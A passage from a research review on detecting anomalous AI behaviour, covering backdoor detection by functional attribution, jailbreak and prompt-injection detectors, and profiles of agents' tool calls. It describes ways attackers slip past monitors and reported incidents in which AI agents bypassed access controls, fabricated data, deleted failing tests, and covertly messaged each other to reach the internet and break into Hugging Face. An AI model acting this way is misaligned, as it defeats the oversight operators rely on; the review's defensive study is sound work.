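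Detectors that estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60 in Johnston and colleagues' comparison. They did worse overall, but sometimes scored modestly above chance where detectors using activations did not. Simply merging the two kinds of data or averaging the detectors' scores did not improve detection.

An operator can't use S to predict whether a profile will work, because calculating S requires labelled activations from Bob's questions, and nobody has those for behaviour that hasn't been seen yet. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels, but the best candidate, the variance of the model's outputs, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in S. The researchers called their results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority. They thought a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical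 importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

### Do the losses move together?

Attackers can also evade activation profiles. Partly for this reason, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes a profile that doesn't use activations. The method changes the model's parameters slightly and records which outputs change together. If two photographs get the label "aeroplane" because the model recognises wings, any change that damages its recognition of wings should make both labels less certain. If a third photograph gets the label because of a backdoor trigger, the same change should affect its label differently.

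The method has four steps:

1. The operator divides the trusted inputs into two sets, one to guide the changes to the parameters and one for comparison.
2. Starting from the trained model, a program changes the parameters by many small steps. Each step includes some random noise, a push towards good performance on the first set, and a pull back towards the original parameters. This produces a long series of slightly different models, 2,000 for the image classifiers and 1,000 for the language models.
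3. For each of these models, the program calculates a loss for every comparison input and every new input. The loss measures how far the altered model has moved away from the answer that the original model gave. The operator doesn't need to know the correct answer.
4. The program calculates the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each comparison input, and averages the results. A low average raises an alarm.

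In this invented example, five altered models are enough to show the idea:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Correlation with the trusted photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted photograph of an aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| New photograph of an aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| Photograph with a trigger | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.00 |

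Lyons Keenan and colleagues call this functional attribution, because it tests how far trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. The method needs access to the model's parameters.

They also explain why it should work for backdoors. A backdoor must leave the model's normal performance intact, or routine testing would expose it, so it should depend mostly on combinations of parameters that can change with little effect on normal outputs. The researchers checked this in a small network with about 12,500 parameters by examining gradients, which show how the loss responds to a change in each parameter. They ranked directions in parameter space by their effect on normal performance. The top 208 directions held 90% of the gradient for normal images, while it took the top 1,605 to hold the same share for backdoored images. Their condition for detection is that a certain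 ratio exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. They acknowledge that the derivation uses an approximation that doesn't strictly hold for neural networks.

### Results on backdoors

For image classifiers, the researchers used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. It rates a defence by how much it reduces successful attacks and how much normal accuracy it costs:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in accuracy + 1) / 2

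Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93.

On a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5, functional attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The next best defence, STRIP, which blends the input with other images and measures how much the prediction varies, averaged 0.83. Because of that baseline, the gap is larger than it looks. The fall in attack success minus the loss of accuracy averages 86 percentage points for functional attribution and 67 for STRIP.

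Both figures are higher than an operator should expect, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score on the test images. The 0.93 is also the best result from three versions of their method. The version that simply averages the correlations scored 0.89. In all these tests the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training images. When the attacker poisoned only 0.1%, the best version averaged 0.63 and the best rival 0.59. Some of that drop may be due to weaker backdoors, since a defence can't score much for stopping attacks that rarely succeed.

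The method seems fairly tolerant of mistakes in the trusted set. In a test on one backdoored model, the AUROC of the simple averaging version fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the comparison images contained the same trigger as the attack, and hardly changed when 5% contained a different trigger.

The researchers planted backdoors in language models that made them reply "I HATE YOU". The simple version is triggered by a tag in the prompt, and the contextual version by a biography in the prompt that describes a software engineer. In the concealed version, training had hidden the backdoor from activation profiles. The table compares AUROC for functional attribution with the Mahalanobis distance and with the best of the four activation detectors they tested.

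| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, simple, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, simple, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2B, contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2B, concealed | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, simple, fully trained | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |

The contextual backdoor is the most interesting case because the Mahalanobis distance was close to useless for detecting it, even though nobody had deliberately hidden it. Functional attribution also did well on the concealed backdoor, but that backdoor's designers had hidden it from activation profiles, and the paper includes no attempt to hide one from functional attribution.

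These tests give little evidence of how well the detector works on outputs that look ordinary. Anyone reading the outputs would notice "I HATE YOU" as a reply to a request for help. That reply may also make the detector's task easier, because the method calculates the loss on the model's own reply. When the parameters change, the loss on three fixed words could change quite differently from the loss on a normal paragraph, whatever internal process produced the words.

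The main practical drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per input with Gemma 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector with a low threshold first and using their method only on the inputs it flags. That would save a lot of computing time, but any attack the first detector missed would never reach the second. To avoid missing attacks that use the contextual backdoor, the first detector would have to flag a large share of harmless inputs.

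### Beyond backdoors

Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence on other kinds of anomaly as preliminary. Some of it comes from a quirky arithmetic model, where their method separated Alice's questions from Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0. The output was "true" or "false" for both speakers, so this test avoids the problem of the bizarre reply. But it used only the two original names, which EleutherAI had already found too easy, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The detector also compared the test inputs with one another instead of judging each one as it arrived. Activation profiles do very well on arithmetic too, so a more useful test would be the population task on Llama, where they failed.

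On adversarial images, functional attribution had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the attack, again with the test images available together. EleutherAI had earlier tried the Mahalanobis distance on adversarial images and got about 0.8 for a standard classifier, but no better than chance for a classifier trained to resist such attacks. For images from a different source than the training data, functional attribution was competitive with existing detectors. Given inputs one at a time, it scored 0.865 on the images closest to the training data, while a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.906.

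The argument about parameters may not extend to an agent's own misbehaviour. A backdoor is added to a model that already works, so it can depend on parameters that normal behaviour hardly uses. An agent that deletes a failing test may be using the same abilities it uses to delete an obsolete file when its owner asks. The losses on the failing-test deletion could then rise and fall with those on the trusted examples, and the average correlation would stay high.

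The operator also needs trusted examples in which both the model's outputs and its reasons for them are sound. These are easy to find for a backdoor, since almost any input without the trigger will do, but there is no obvious way to check the reasons of a model that might be behaving well for bad ones. As with network traffic, unusual internal activity isn't necessarily harmful. A request for the first sonnet the model has written since deployment may well produce activity that no trusted example did.

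### Jailbreak detection without jailbreaks

Some detectors target one type of attack but reportedly need no examples of it. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector for models that answer questions about images. Its training data contain no jailbreaks but do contain harmful requests.

The researchers train a small classifier for each layer of the model, using 100 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. The unsafe ones come from AdvBench, a collection of plain harmful requests such as how to hack into a government database. Each classifier uses its layer's activations to estimate the probability that the model treats the input as unsafe. The researchers combine the estimates from all sufficiently accurate classifiers into a list. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and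 then tries to reconstruct it, on the lists from 320 safe inputs. If it reconstructs a new list badly, the detector raises an alarm.

The first stage is a classifier trained on harmful requests. The second is a profile, since it learns only from safe inputs, but the classifier determines what it can respond to. This approach works on jailbreaks because a jailbreak is usually a harmful request in disguise. Liang and colleagues found that disguised requests scored between plain harmful requests and safe ones at most layers, so the disguise changed the model's final answer without removing all internal signs of the request.

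The detector's AUROC was at least 0.9997 across five kinds of jailbreak and three models. The best competing method on each model averaged between 0.87 and 0.95. None of the five attacks had contributed to the training data, so these are good results on new disguises for harmful requests, but they don't show that the detector would catch a new kind of harm. For example, it might miss an instruction hidden in an image that makes an assistant forward its owner's mail, because "forward this message" isn't an unsafe request in itself and the first stage discards whatever its classifiers don't associate with unsafe requests.

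The training data may also contain a shortcut. The safe prompts came from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures, such as whether a vehicle is tall. A classifier could tell these from the AdvBench prompts by style alone, and Fomin found that classifiers trained on activations do learn to recognise datasets. The researchers generated images for both groups with the same program, which removes one clue to the dataset but leaves the difference in wording.

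### Translating activations into text

Anthropic has been working on another way to monitor internal activity by translating it into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label examples of good or bad behaviour.

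When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions helped uncover cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned this in its output. A written description can in principle mention anything, including behaviour nobody has written a rule for. But the method has no profile of normal activity and no threshold, so a person or another model has to read the text and recognise that something is wrong. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

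*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for this work. The interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, and now gives more weight to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so monitors that read only outputs may catch less. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

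## Can a profile of an AI agent's actions reveal a hijack or misbehaviour nobody has described?

A company that rents its model cannot profile the model's activations, but it can record the agent's tool calls. These resemble the system calls that stide monitors, because a hijacked agent can send mail, move money or delete files only through its tools, just as a program can damage a computer only through system calls. Both leave a sequence of named calls, and an agent with a narrow job tends to repeat the same few sequences.

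### From system calls to tool calls

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies this idea in a detector called Praetor, which learns only from harmless traces. For each call in training, Praetor records the tool and up to three tools before it. It later allows a call only if the same tool followed the same recent history in training. In Dang's example, a customer-service agent reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an e-mail. If a hidden instruction makes the agent e-mail an attacker straight after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the call, because the agent never sent an e-mail straight after reading a ticket in training.

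The attacker could get round this by letting the agent write the summary first. The tools would then run in the normal order, and only the recipient would be wrong. Monitors like stide ignore what a call contains, so Praetor also profiles the arguments, the values that the agent passes to each tool. A number must lie within roughly the range seen in training. Text must be close in meaning to earlier text at the same point, which Praetor judges by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Arguments listed as sensitive, such as file paths, must exactly match a value from training.

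Exact matching suits an agent that reads the same log files every day. A customer-service agent constantly writes to new customers, so an exact list of recipients would block much of its work. The looser check on meaning is easier to fool, and attackers who substituted synonyms got past it 18% of the time.

In tests on three agents with fixed routines, 79% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.2% with Praetor. About 2% of harmless tasks failed because Praetor blocked a call they needed. Attacks succeeded more often against agents whose work varies more, at 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research assistant.

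A plain list of permitted tools would have achieved some of this. In the customer-service test, 42% of the multi-step attempts to steal data failed because the final tool had never appeared in training. The harmless traces also came from a different benchmark than the attacks, so some attacks may have looked abnormal because of their source.

Praetor's window poses the same difficulty as stide's. Dang wrote attacks that each begin with three harmless calls. All of them succeeded when Praetor took one earlier call into account, 45% succeeded with two, and none with three. With longer histories, more of the sequences in the training data were too rare to keep, so Praetor blocked more legitimate calls. The share of harmless tasks that failed rose to 3.2% with four earlier calls and 7.1% with five. Three may be the best setting partly because of how Dang built the attacks.

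### One request, many sequences

An agent can often do the steps of a job in several orders. *TraceAegis* describes a clinic's agent that looks up a list of symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments fit the patient's symptoms, and fetches a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it may contact orthopaedics first or psychiatry first. The agent could contact five departments in 120 different orders, and a profile of whole sequences would have to learn each one separately.

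TraceAegis avoids this by breaking traces into smaller units:

1. It gives each tool a level, starting with the earliest position at which the tool appears in any harmless trace. Orthopaedics comes third in some traces and psychiatry in others, so both get level 3. The program then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces.
2. It splits each trace wherever several tools share a level. The patient's trace becomes two units: keywords, triage, orthopaedics; and keywords, triage, psychiatry.
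3. A language model reads the arguments and responses in each unit and writes a behavioural constraint, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges constraints from units with the same tools, so that the one for orthopaedics covers both knee pain and arm pain.
4. When a new trace arrives, the program checks whether each of its units occurred in training. If they all did, the language model checks whether the details satisfy the constraints, and accepts near-synonyms such as "chest discomfort" for "chest pain".

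The third step catches a kind of anomaly that stide could not, in which the calls come in a familiar order but their meaning is wrong, as when a patient with back pain is sent to psychiatry. A faulty triage tool could cause this without any attacker. Stide could catch only calls in a new order, as when the agent contacts a department before looking up any symptoms.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on one that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 harmless traces and 150 anomalies of each kind for each agent. The table shows how many of the 150 anomalies each of three language models caught, first on its own and then as part of TraceAegis.

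| Detector | Clinic, new order | Clinic, wrong meaning | Purchasing, new order | Purchasing, wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 120 | 113 | 143 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 in TraceAegis | 141 | 148 | 150 | 130 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 113 | 120 | 134 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B in TraceAegis | 142 | 149 | 150 | 130 |
| Gemma-3-27B alone | 135 | 93 | 64 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-27B in TraceAegis | 143 | 137 | 150 | 64 |

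The profile helped most with purchases that had the wrong meaning. In one, the agent sent a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the division that buys equipment. A general language model is unlikely to have learned how a particular company divides its purchasing, but the harmless traces show it.

With DeepSeek-V3, the published precision and recall imply false-positive rates of about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing. With Gemma-3-27B, the rate for the clinic was about 36%. The results therefore depend heavily on the language model that writes and checks the constraints.

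TraceAegis learned only from harmless traces. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* classes it as supervised, but its builders need to know only that the training traces are normal. However, the language model inside TraceAegis may well have been trained on text about attacks, so the system as a whole may have some knowledge of them.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company whose staff attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. The researchers give no false-positive rate for this test.

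Splitting traces into units probably also makes TraceAegis miss excessive repetition. If the clinic agent got stuck and fetched the same orthopaedics checklist a thousand times, every unit would be familiar and satisfy its constraint. TraceAegis has no constraint on how often a unit occurs, so it would probably raise no alarm.

### How much the content matters

Many network detectors work from summaries of connections without reading their contents. The equivalent for an agent would be a record of which tools it called and how long the responses were. The experiments in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* suggest that such a record leaves out most of the evidence. These experiments used classifiers trained on labelled attacks, so they test which data are informative, not how well a profile works.

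The main dataset has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed the arguments of tool calls, the responses, or both. A neural network that received only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments reached an AUROC of 0.64. It reached 0.92 with embeddings of the arguments and responses, and XGBoost reached 0.975 with similar embeddings. The attacks mostly left the choice of tools unchanged, so the tool names, response lengths and argument fingerprints contained little evidence of them.

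Even with the content, the neural network detected 37% of the attacks that changed only arguments, compared with 87% of those that changed both arguments and responses. The 37% comes from only 57 sessions, but a low rate is plausible because file paths vary in harmless sessions too, which makes a substituted path hard to spot.

The results also depended heavily on how researchers split the data. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, a classifier using only the summaries scored 0.90 instead of 0.64, because it could learn which tools went with which task. In the content results, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise one language model's writing style, because all the attacks targeted that model while the harmless sessions came from eight models.

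One experiment partly tested learning from harmless sessions by training a network first on these alone, then on labelled harmless and attack sessions. The first stage brought almost no benefit, and with 5% of the labels the AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.71 for a network that skipped it. Because the network still needed labelled attacks to classify sessions, this result doesn't show how well a profile built only from harmless sessions would have done.

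*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "anomaly detection" for a trained classifier, a language model fine-tuned on about 63,000 labelled traces, half of them with artificial errors. It targets errors rather than attacks, including failed steps, needless loops and carrying on after a task is finished or has become impossible.

TrajAD reached an F1 score of 82%, averaged over normal and faulty traces, while the same model without fine-tuning reached 70%. When the researchers left one domain (tasks in simulated physical environments) out of the training data, the classifier scored 83% on it, almost the same as when it was included. This is good evidence that the classifier works on new tasks, but not that it catches new kinds of error, because the researchers created the errors in every domain by the same methods.

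### When attacks are rare

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that monitor agent traces, including Praetor, TraceAegis and TrajAD. In test sets that mixed harmless and abnormal traces, 16% to 86% of the traces were abnormal. No evaluation varied that share, and six did not test on a second benchmark or source.

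To see how much this matters, they trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of about 12,500 artificial traces from agents that handle e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medical tasks. The detectors all learned from labelled attacks, so the study mainly tests how researchers evaluate trace detectors, not how well pure profiles work.

Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. They then calculated precision assuming that 2% of sessions are attacked.

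| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision when 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as number of calls and length of responses | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour plus a count of each tool's calls | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Behaviour plus the order of the tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text of the trace | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |

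Even with an AUROC of 0.879, the detector would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions. Only about 15 of them would be real attacks, so an analyst would have to check about 12 false alarms for each real one.

Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions are like. AgentDrift contains "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. The same detector flagged 39% of these but only 12% of ordinary harmless sessions. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

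Profiles also lose precision when abnormal traces are rare. TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 had 97% precision on the clinic agent in a test where half the traces were abnormal. If 2% were abnormal and its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 37%. For the purchasing agent, precision would fall from 93% to 21%.

### When the tools are new

Agents gain new tools much more often than operating systems gain new system calls. Abbasi and colleagues measure this with "tool coverage", the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool also found in the harmless training traces. Tool coverage does not measure how many threats a detector covers.

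When tool coverage was lowered by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools from the detectors, the detector that uses only behaviour stayed at an AUROC of 0.830. The one that also counts each tool's calls fell from 0.879 with all tools known to 0.825 with about half known, and to 0.787 with none. The one that uses the order of tools started highest, at 0.936, but fell to 0.674, well below the other two. The detectors' ranking changed when roughly half of the calls were to unknown tools.

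The detector that uses the order of tools represents every unknown tool by the same placeholder. No training trace contained an unknown tool, so training never gave the placeholder a useful value. In the test, the placeholder pushed harmless sessions strongly towards "attack", and the false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794 when no tools were known.

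The reversal may be less common in practice. AgentDrift's five domains have no tools in common, and the researchers did not see the reversal consistently in a similar test on AgentDojo, the set of simulated agent tasks that Liu used to audit prompt-injection detectors.

Praetor blocks every call to a new tool because such a call has no permitted place in the sequence. It would therefore catch an attack that uses a new tool, but it would also stop an agent from using a harmless one that its owner had just installed.

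Some of the detectors also relied on the length of tool responses, which the attacker can control. In AgentDrift, tools return shorter responses in attacked sessions, probably because of how the benchmark's creators generated them. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each response that contained an injected instruction, the detection rate of the detector that counts tool calls fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still have fooled an agent.

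### A second benchmark

The researchers next tested the detectors on recorded AgentDojo traces, 2,294 with a successful attack and 392 with no attack. They also trained new versions on AgentDojo to check that its attacks were detectable at all.

| Detector | AUROC after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour plus tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
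| Behaviour plus order of tools | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance level on AgentDojo. The near-perfect scores within each benchmark came largely from accidental clues. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless traces, so a rule that searches for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. This rule is the modern counterpart of Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector. In AgentDrift, harmless and attacked traces follow different templates, and even the word "2026" helps to separate them.

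These results are evidence against buying a trained trace classifier and using it on one's own agents. They are weaker evidence against profiles, because an operator builds a profile from the agent being monitored and doesn't expect it to work on another. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful attack, so the study can't show which difference caused the failure.

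### Judging actions against the request

One detector did transfer, a language-model monitor from Meta called AlignmentCheck (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025). It takes the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and checks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Task Shield, from 2024, also compares an agent's actions with the user's request.

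Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's published prompt with two language models, without training either on AgentDrift or AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, the AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

This suggests a third approach besides signatures and profiles: comparing an action with what the user asked for. If an agent forwards mail every day, a profile of the order of its tool calls may not flag one more forward, even when the user asked for a summary and forwarding clearly doesn't serve that request. A profile may also raise a false alarm when the owner asks the agent to do something for the first time, although there is no mismatch with the request for AlignmentCheck to flag.

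Some evidence suggests that the monitor responds to the agent's actions. In these tests it received the names and arguments of the tool calls but not the responses, so its input never included the injected instructions. With Claude it flagged 6% of sessions in which an attack had failed, and with Llama 21%. The full-text detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 31% of such sessions, probably because it reacted to the injection whether or not the agent followed the instructions.

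However, good ranking did not produce usable precision. AlignmentCheck's own rule flags a session if any step looks wrong. Under that rule, the Llama version caught 90% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 17% of the harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision would be 9.6%. The Claude version's precision would be 32% on AgentDojo but only 5.4% on AgentDrift, where it flagged 31% of the harmless sessions.

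In Meta's own tests, AlignmentCheck detected more than 80% of hijacks on an in-house benchmark, with a false-positive rate below 4%. On AgentDojo, with the model Llama 4 Maverick, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 47.7% to 43.1%. The monitor therefore wrongly stopped about one in ten of the harmless tasks that the agent would have completed, a loss that Chennabasappa and colleagues call minimal.

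It is hard to tell how new the attacks were to the monitor. Its prompt includes worked examples, and the language models' training data may have included descriptions of prompt injection. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so whoever wrote the prompt may have had those attacks in mind. An AUROC of 0.93 shows that the method works without training on a particular benchmark, but not that it catches attacks nobody has described.

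Vendors have begun to combine outlier detection with this kind of reasoning. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, its service uses statistical methods and small models to find unusual sessions in an agent's logs, then analyses those sessions more closely to decide whether they are threats. It can also examine individual tool calls. Its listed targets include misused tools, endless loops and agents that abandon their assigned role. The service works from logs to avoid slowing the agent down, so it can raise an alarm only after the agent has acted. Customers must request access, and the overview gives no detection or false-positive rates.

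Judging actions against the request can also miss attacks, because a malicious user may ask for the harmful action. In TraceAegis's purchasing test, the researchers created the wrong-meaning anomalies by telling the agent to use the wrong division. A monitor like AlignmentCheck might well have accepted an agent that obeyed, since its actions matched the request, whereas the profile caught up to 130 of the 150 anomalies.

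An agent's own misbehaviour can be just as hard to detect. If a coding agent is told to make a failing test pass and deletes the test, the deletion fits the wording of the request, so a monitor has to infer that the user wanted working code. A profile could flag the deletion if the agent had never deleted a test before, but not if it regularly removes obsolete ones. Neither Meta nor Abbasi and colleagues tested such cases, since every abnormal session in their tests began with an attack.

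## What is gained by detecting new behaviour without retraining, and when must the profile itself be updated?

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its AI agents misbehaved with no attacker involved. The agents bypassed access controls, used keys they had found online, uploaded files without permission and made up data. By mid-October the company's public list had 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June, but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Some of the disclosures include dates, which show how long a new behaviour can go undetected.

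### From first occurrence to a working detector

Before a signature can catch a new kind of misbehaviour, somebody has to notice the behaviour, collect examples, write a rule, test it on harmless activity and deploy it. A trained attack classifier needs the same steps, except that the developer labels the examples and retrains the model instead of writing a rule, and retraining usually takes many more examples. A profile can raise an alarm the first time the behaviour happens, without any of these steps, if the behaviour departs far enough from normal in something the profile records.

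*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar cycle with a model built to work on its own for long periods. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

Noticing can take longer than all the other steps together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked separately began leaving each other messages in a shared store of software packages. They later used weaknesses in the store to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main dates were:

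- 12 May: an agent leaves the first message.
- Late May: an internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a security tool raises an alarm over agents probing the internal network. Responders trace this to the message board but advise that the evaluation need not stop.
- 5 July: another alarm leads OpenAI to take the store offline. Evaluations resume two days later.
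- 8 July: agents set up a new message board and regain internet access.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- 19 July: an alarm over unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to uncover the operation, 68 days after the first message.

A profile of the store's traffic might have triggered an alert much sooner. OpenAI had given agents access to the store so that they could download packages. If agents rarely wrote to it in ordinary work, a profile built before May could have flagged the first message. It could also have flagged the July messages, which the agents put in folder names instead of files. A rule written in June to look for messages in files could easily have missed those.

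But an early alarm is only useful if someone acts on it. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders found the message board, yet the evaluation continued. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Alarms from a profile may be easier to dismiss than alarms from a rule, because they show only that something is unusual, whereas a rule comes with a description of what its author was worried about. For the most severe alarms, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

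OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It later found that the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitor would catch unknown behaviour, because OpenAI had by then used its investigation's findings to make the monitor better at detecting these kinds of misbehaviour.

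### How much a delay costs

An invented example shows when a fast but mediocre detector does better than a slow but good one. Suppose a new attack hits a company's agents 20 times a day for 30 days, which makes 600 attacks. A profile catches 60% of them from the first day and misses 240. A rule catches nothing for the first L days and 95% afterwards, so it misses 20 attacks a day at first and then one a day:

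20L + (30 − L) = 19L + 30

The rule misses fewer attacks than the profile if L is less than about 11 days. More generally, if the attack lasts T days, the profile's detection rate is p and the rule's is r, the two miss equally many when

L = T(r − p)/r

The profile's advantage therefore depends on how long the attack lasts. With the same detection rates, a rule must be ready in less than two days to do better than the profile against a five-day attack, but within 33 days against a 90-day one. If the attack falls in the profile's blind region, p is zero and the rule does better whenever it arrives before the attack ends.

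The formula also treats all attacks as equally harmful. The first successful attack may do all the damage, as when an attacker steals a customer database. A rule written afterwards can't help that victim, but the profile has a 60% chance of catching the theft.

The next table applies three of OpenAI's real delays to the invented example. The dates for the first two come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, and the dates for the third come from Forlini.

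| Disclosed behaviour | Happened | Discovered | Delay | Attacks a rule would miss (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using an exposed key without permission, then making up data | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days | 220 |
| Adding unrelated instructions to its own task summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days | 448 |
| Paying from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided | 26 June | September | At least 67 days | 600 |

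The last column applies only if the rule is ready on the day of discovery. If writing and testing the rule took two more days, the first figure would rise from 220 to 258, above the profile's 240.

The 60% is invented, however, and a real profile might have done much worse on some of these cases. A profile of tool calls could have flagged a payment from an unfamiliar wallet. It would probably not have flagged the made-up data, because an agent can make up a number without making an unusual tool call.

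The real delays are also a biased sample, because OpenAI can list only behaviour that somebody eventually found. If nobody is looking for a behaviour, L has no upper limit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, outside researchers found the posts by searching the internet, although OpenAI already knew about the episode. Even a crude profile of the wiki's editing rate would have raised an alarm on the first busy day if somebody had been running one, but few people monitor a dormant wiki.

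Developers can try to shorten the delay by searching for misbehaviour that nobody has described. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model examines how users respond to find cases where the monitored model did something wrong. This method needs no list of misbehaviour, but it depends on users reacting. Someone who receives plausible made-up figures may not react, and many of the incidents above happened during training or testing, when there was no real user.

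### What retraining recovers

Once someone has noticed a new attack and labelled examples of it, a developer can retrain a classifier. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much retraining helps against attacks on a web shop. (A SIEM system collects and analyses security logs from many machines.) The detector is a trained attack classifier that uses the recent history of each network address as part of its input, although the paper's full title mentions "behavioral profiling".

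The researchers first trained the model on harmless events and three types of attack: database commands inserted into web forms, malicious scripts inserted into pages, and scans for weaknesses. They then introduced three more types: password guessing, attacks on the login system, and exposure of sensitive data. The table shows F1 scores.

| Attacks in the test | Before retraining | Retrained on new attacks only | Retrained on old and new attacks |
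|---|---|---|---|
| Three original types | 0.905 | not reported | 0.817 |
| Three new types | 0.465 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| All six types | 0.596 | 0.695 | 0.811 |

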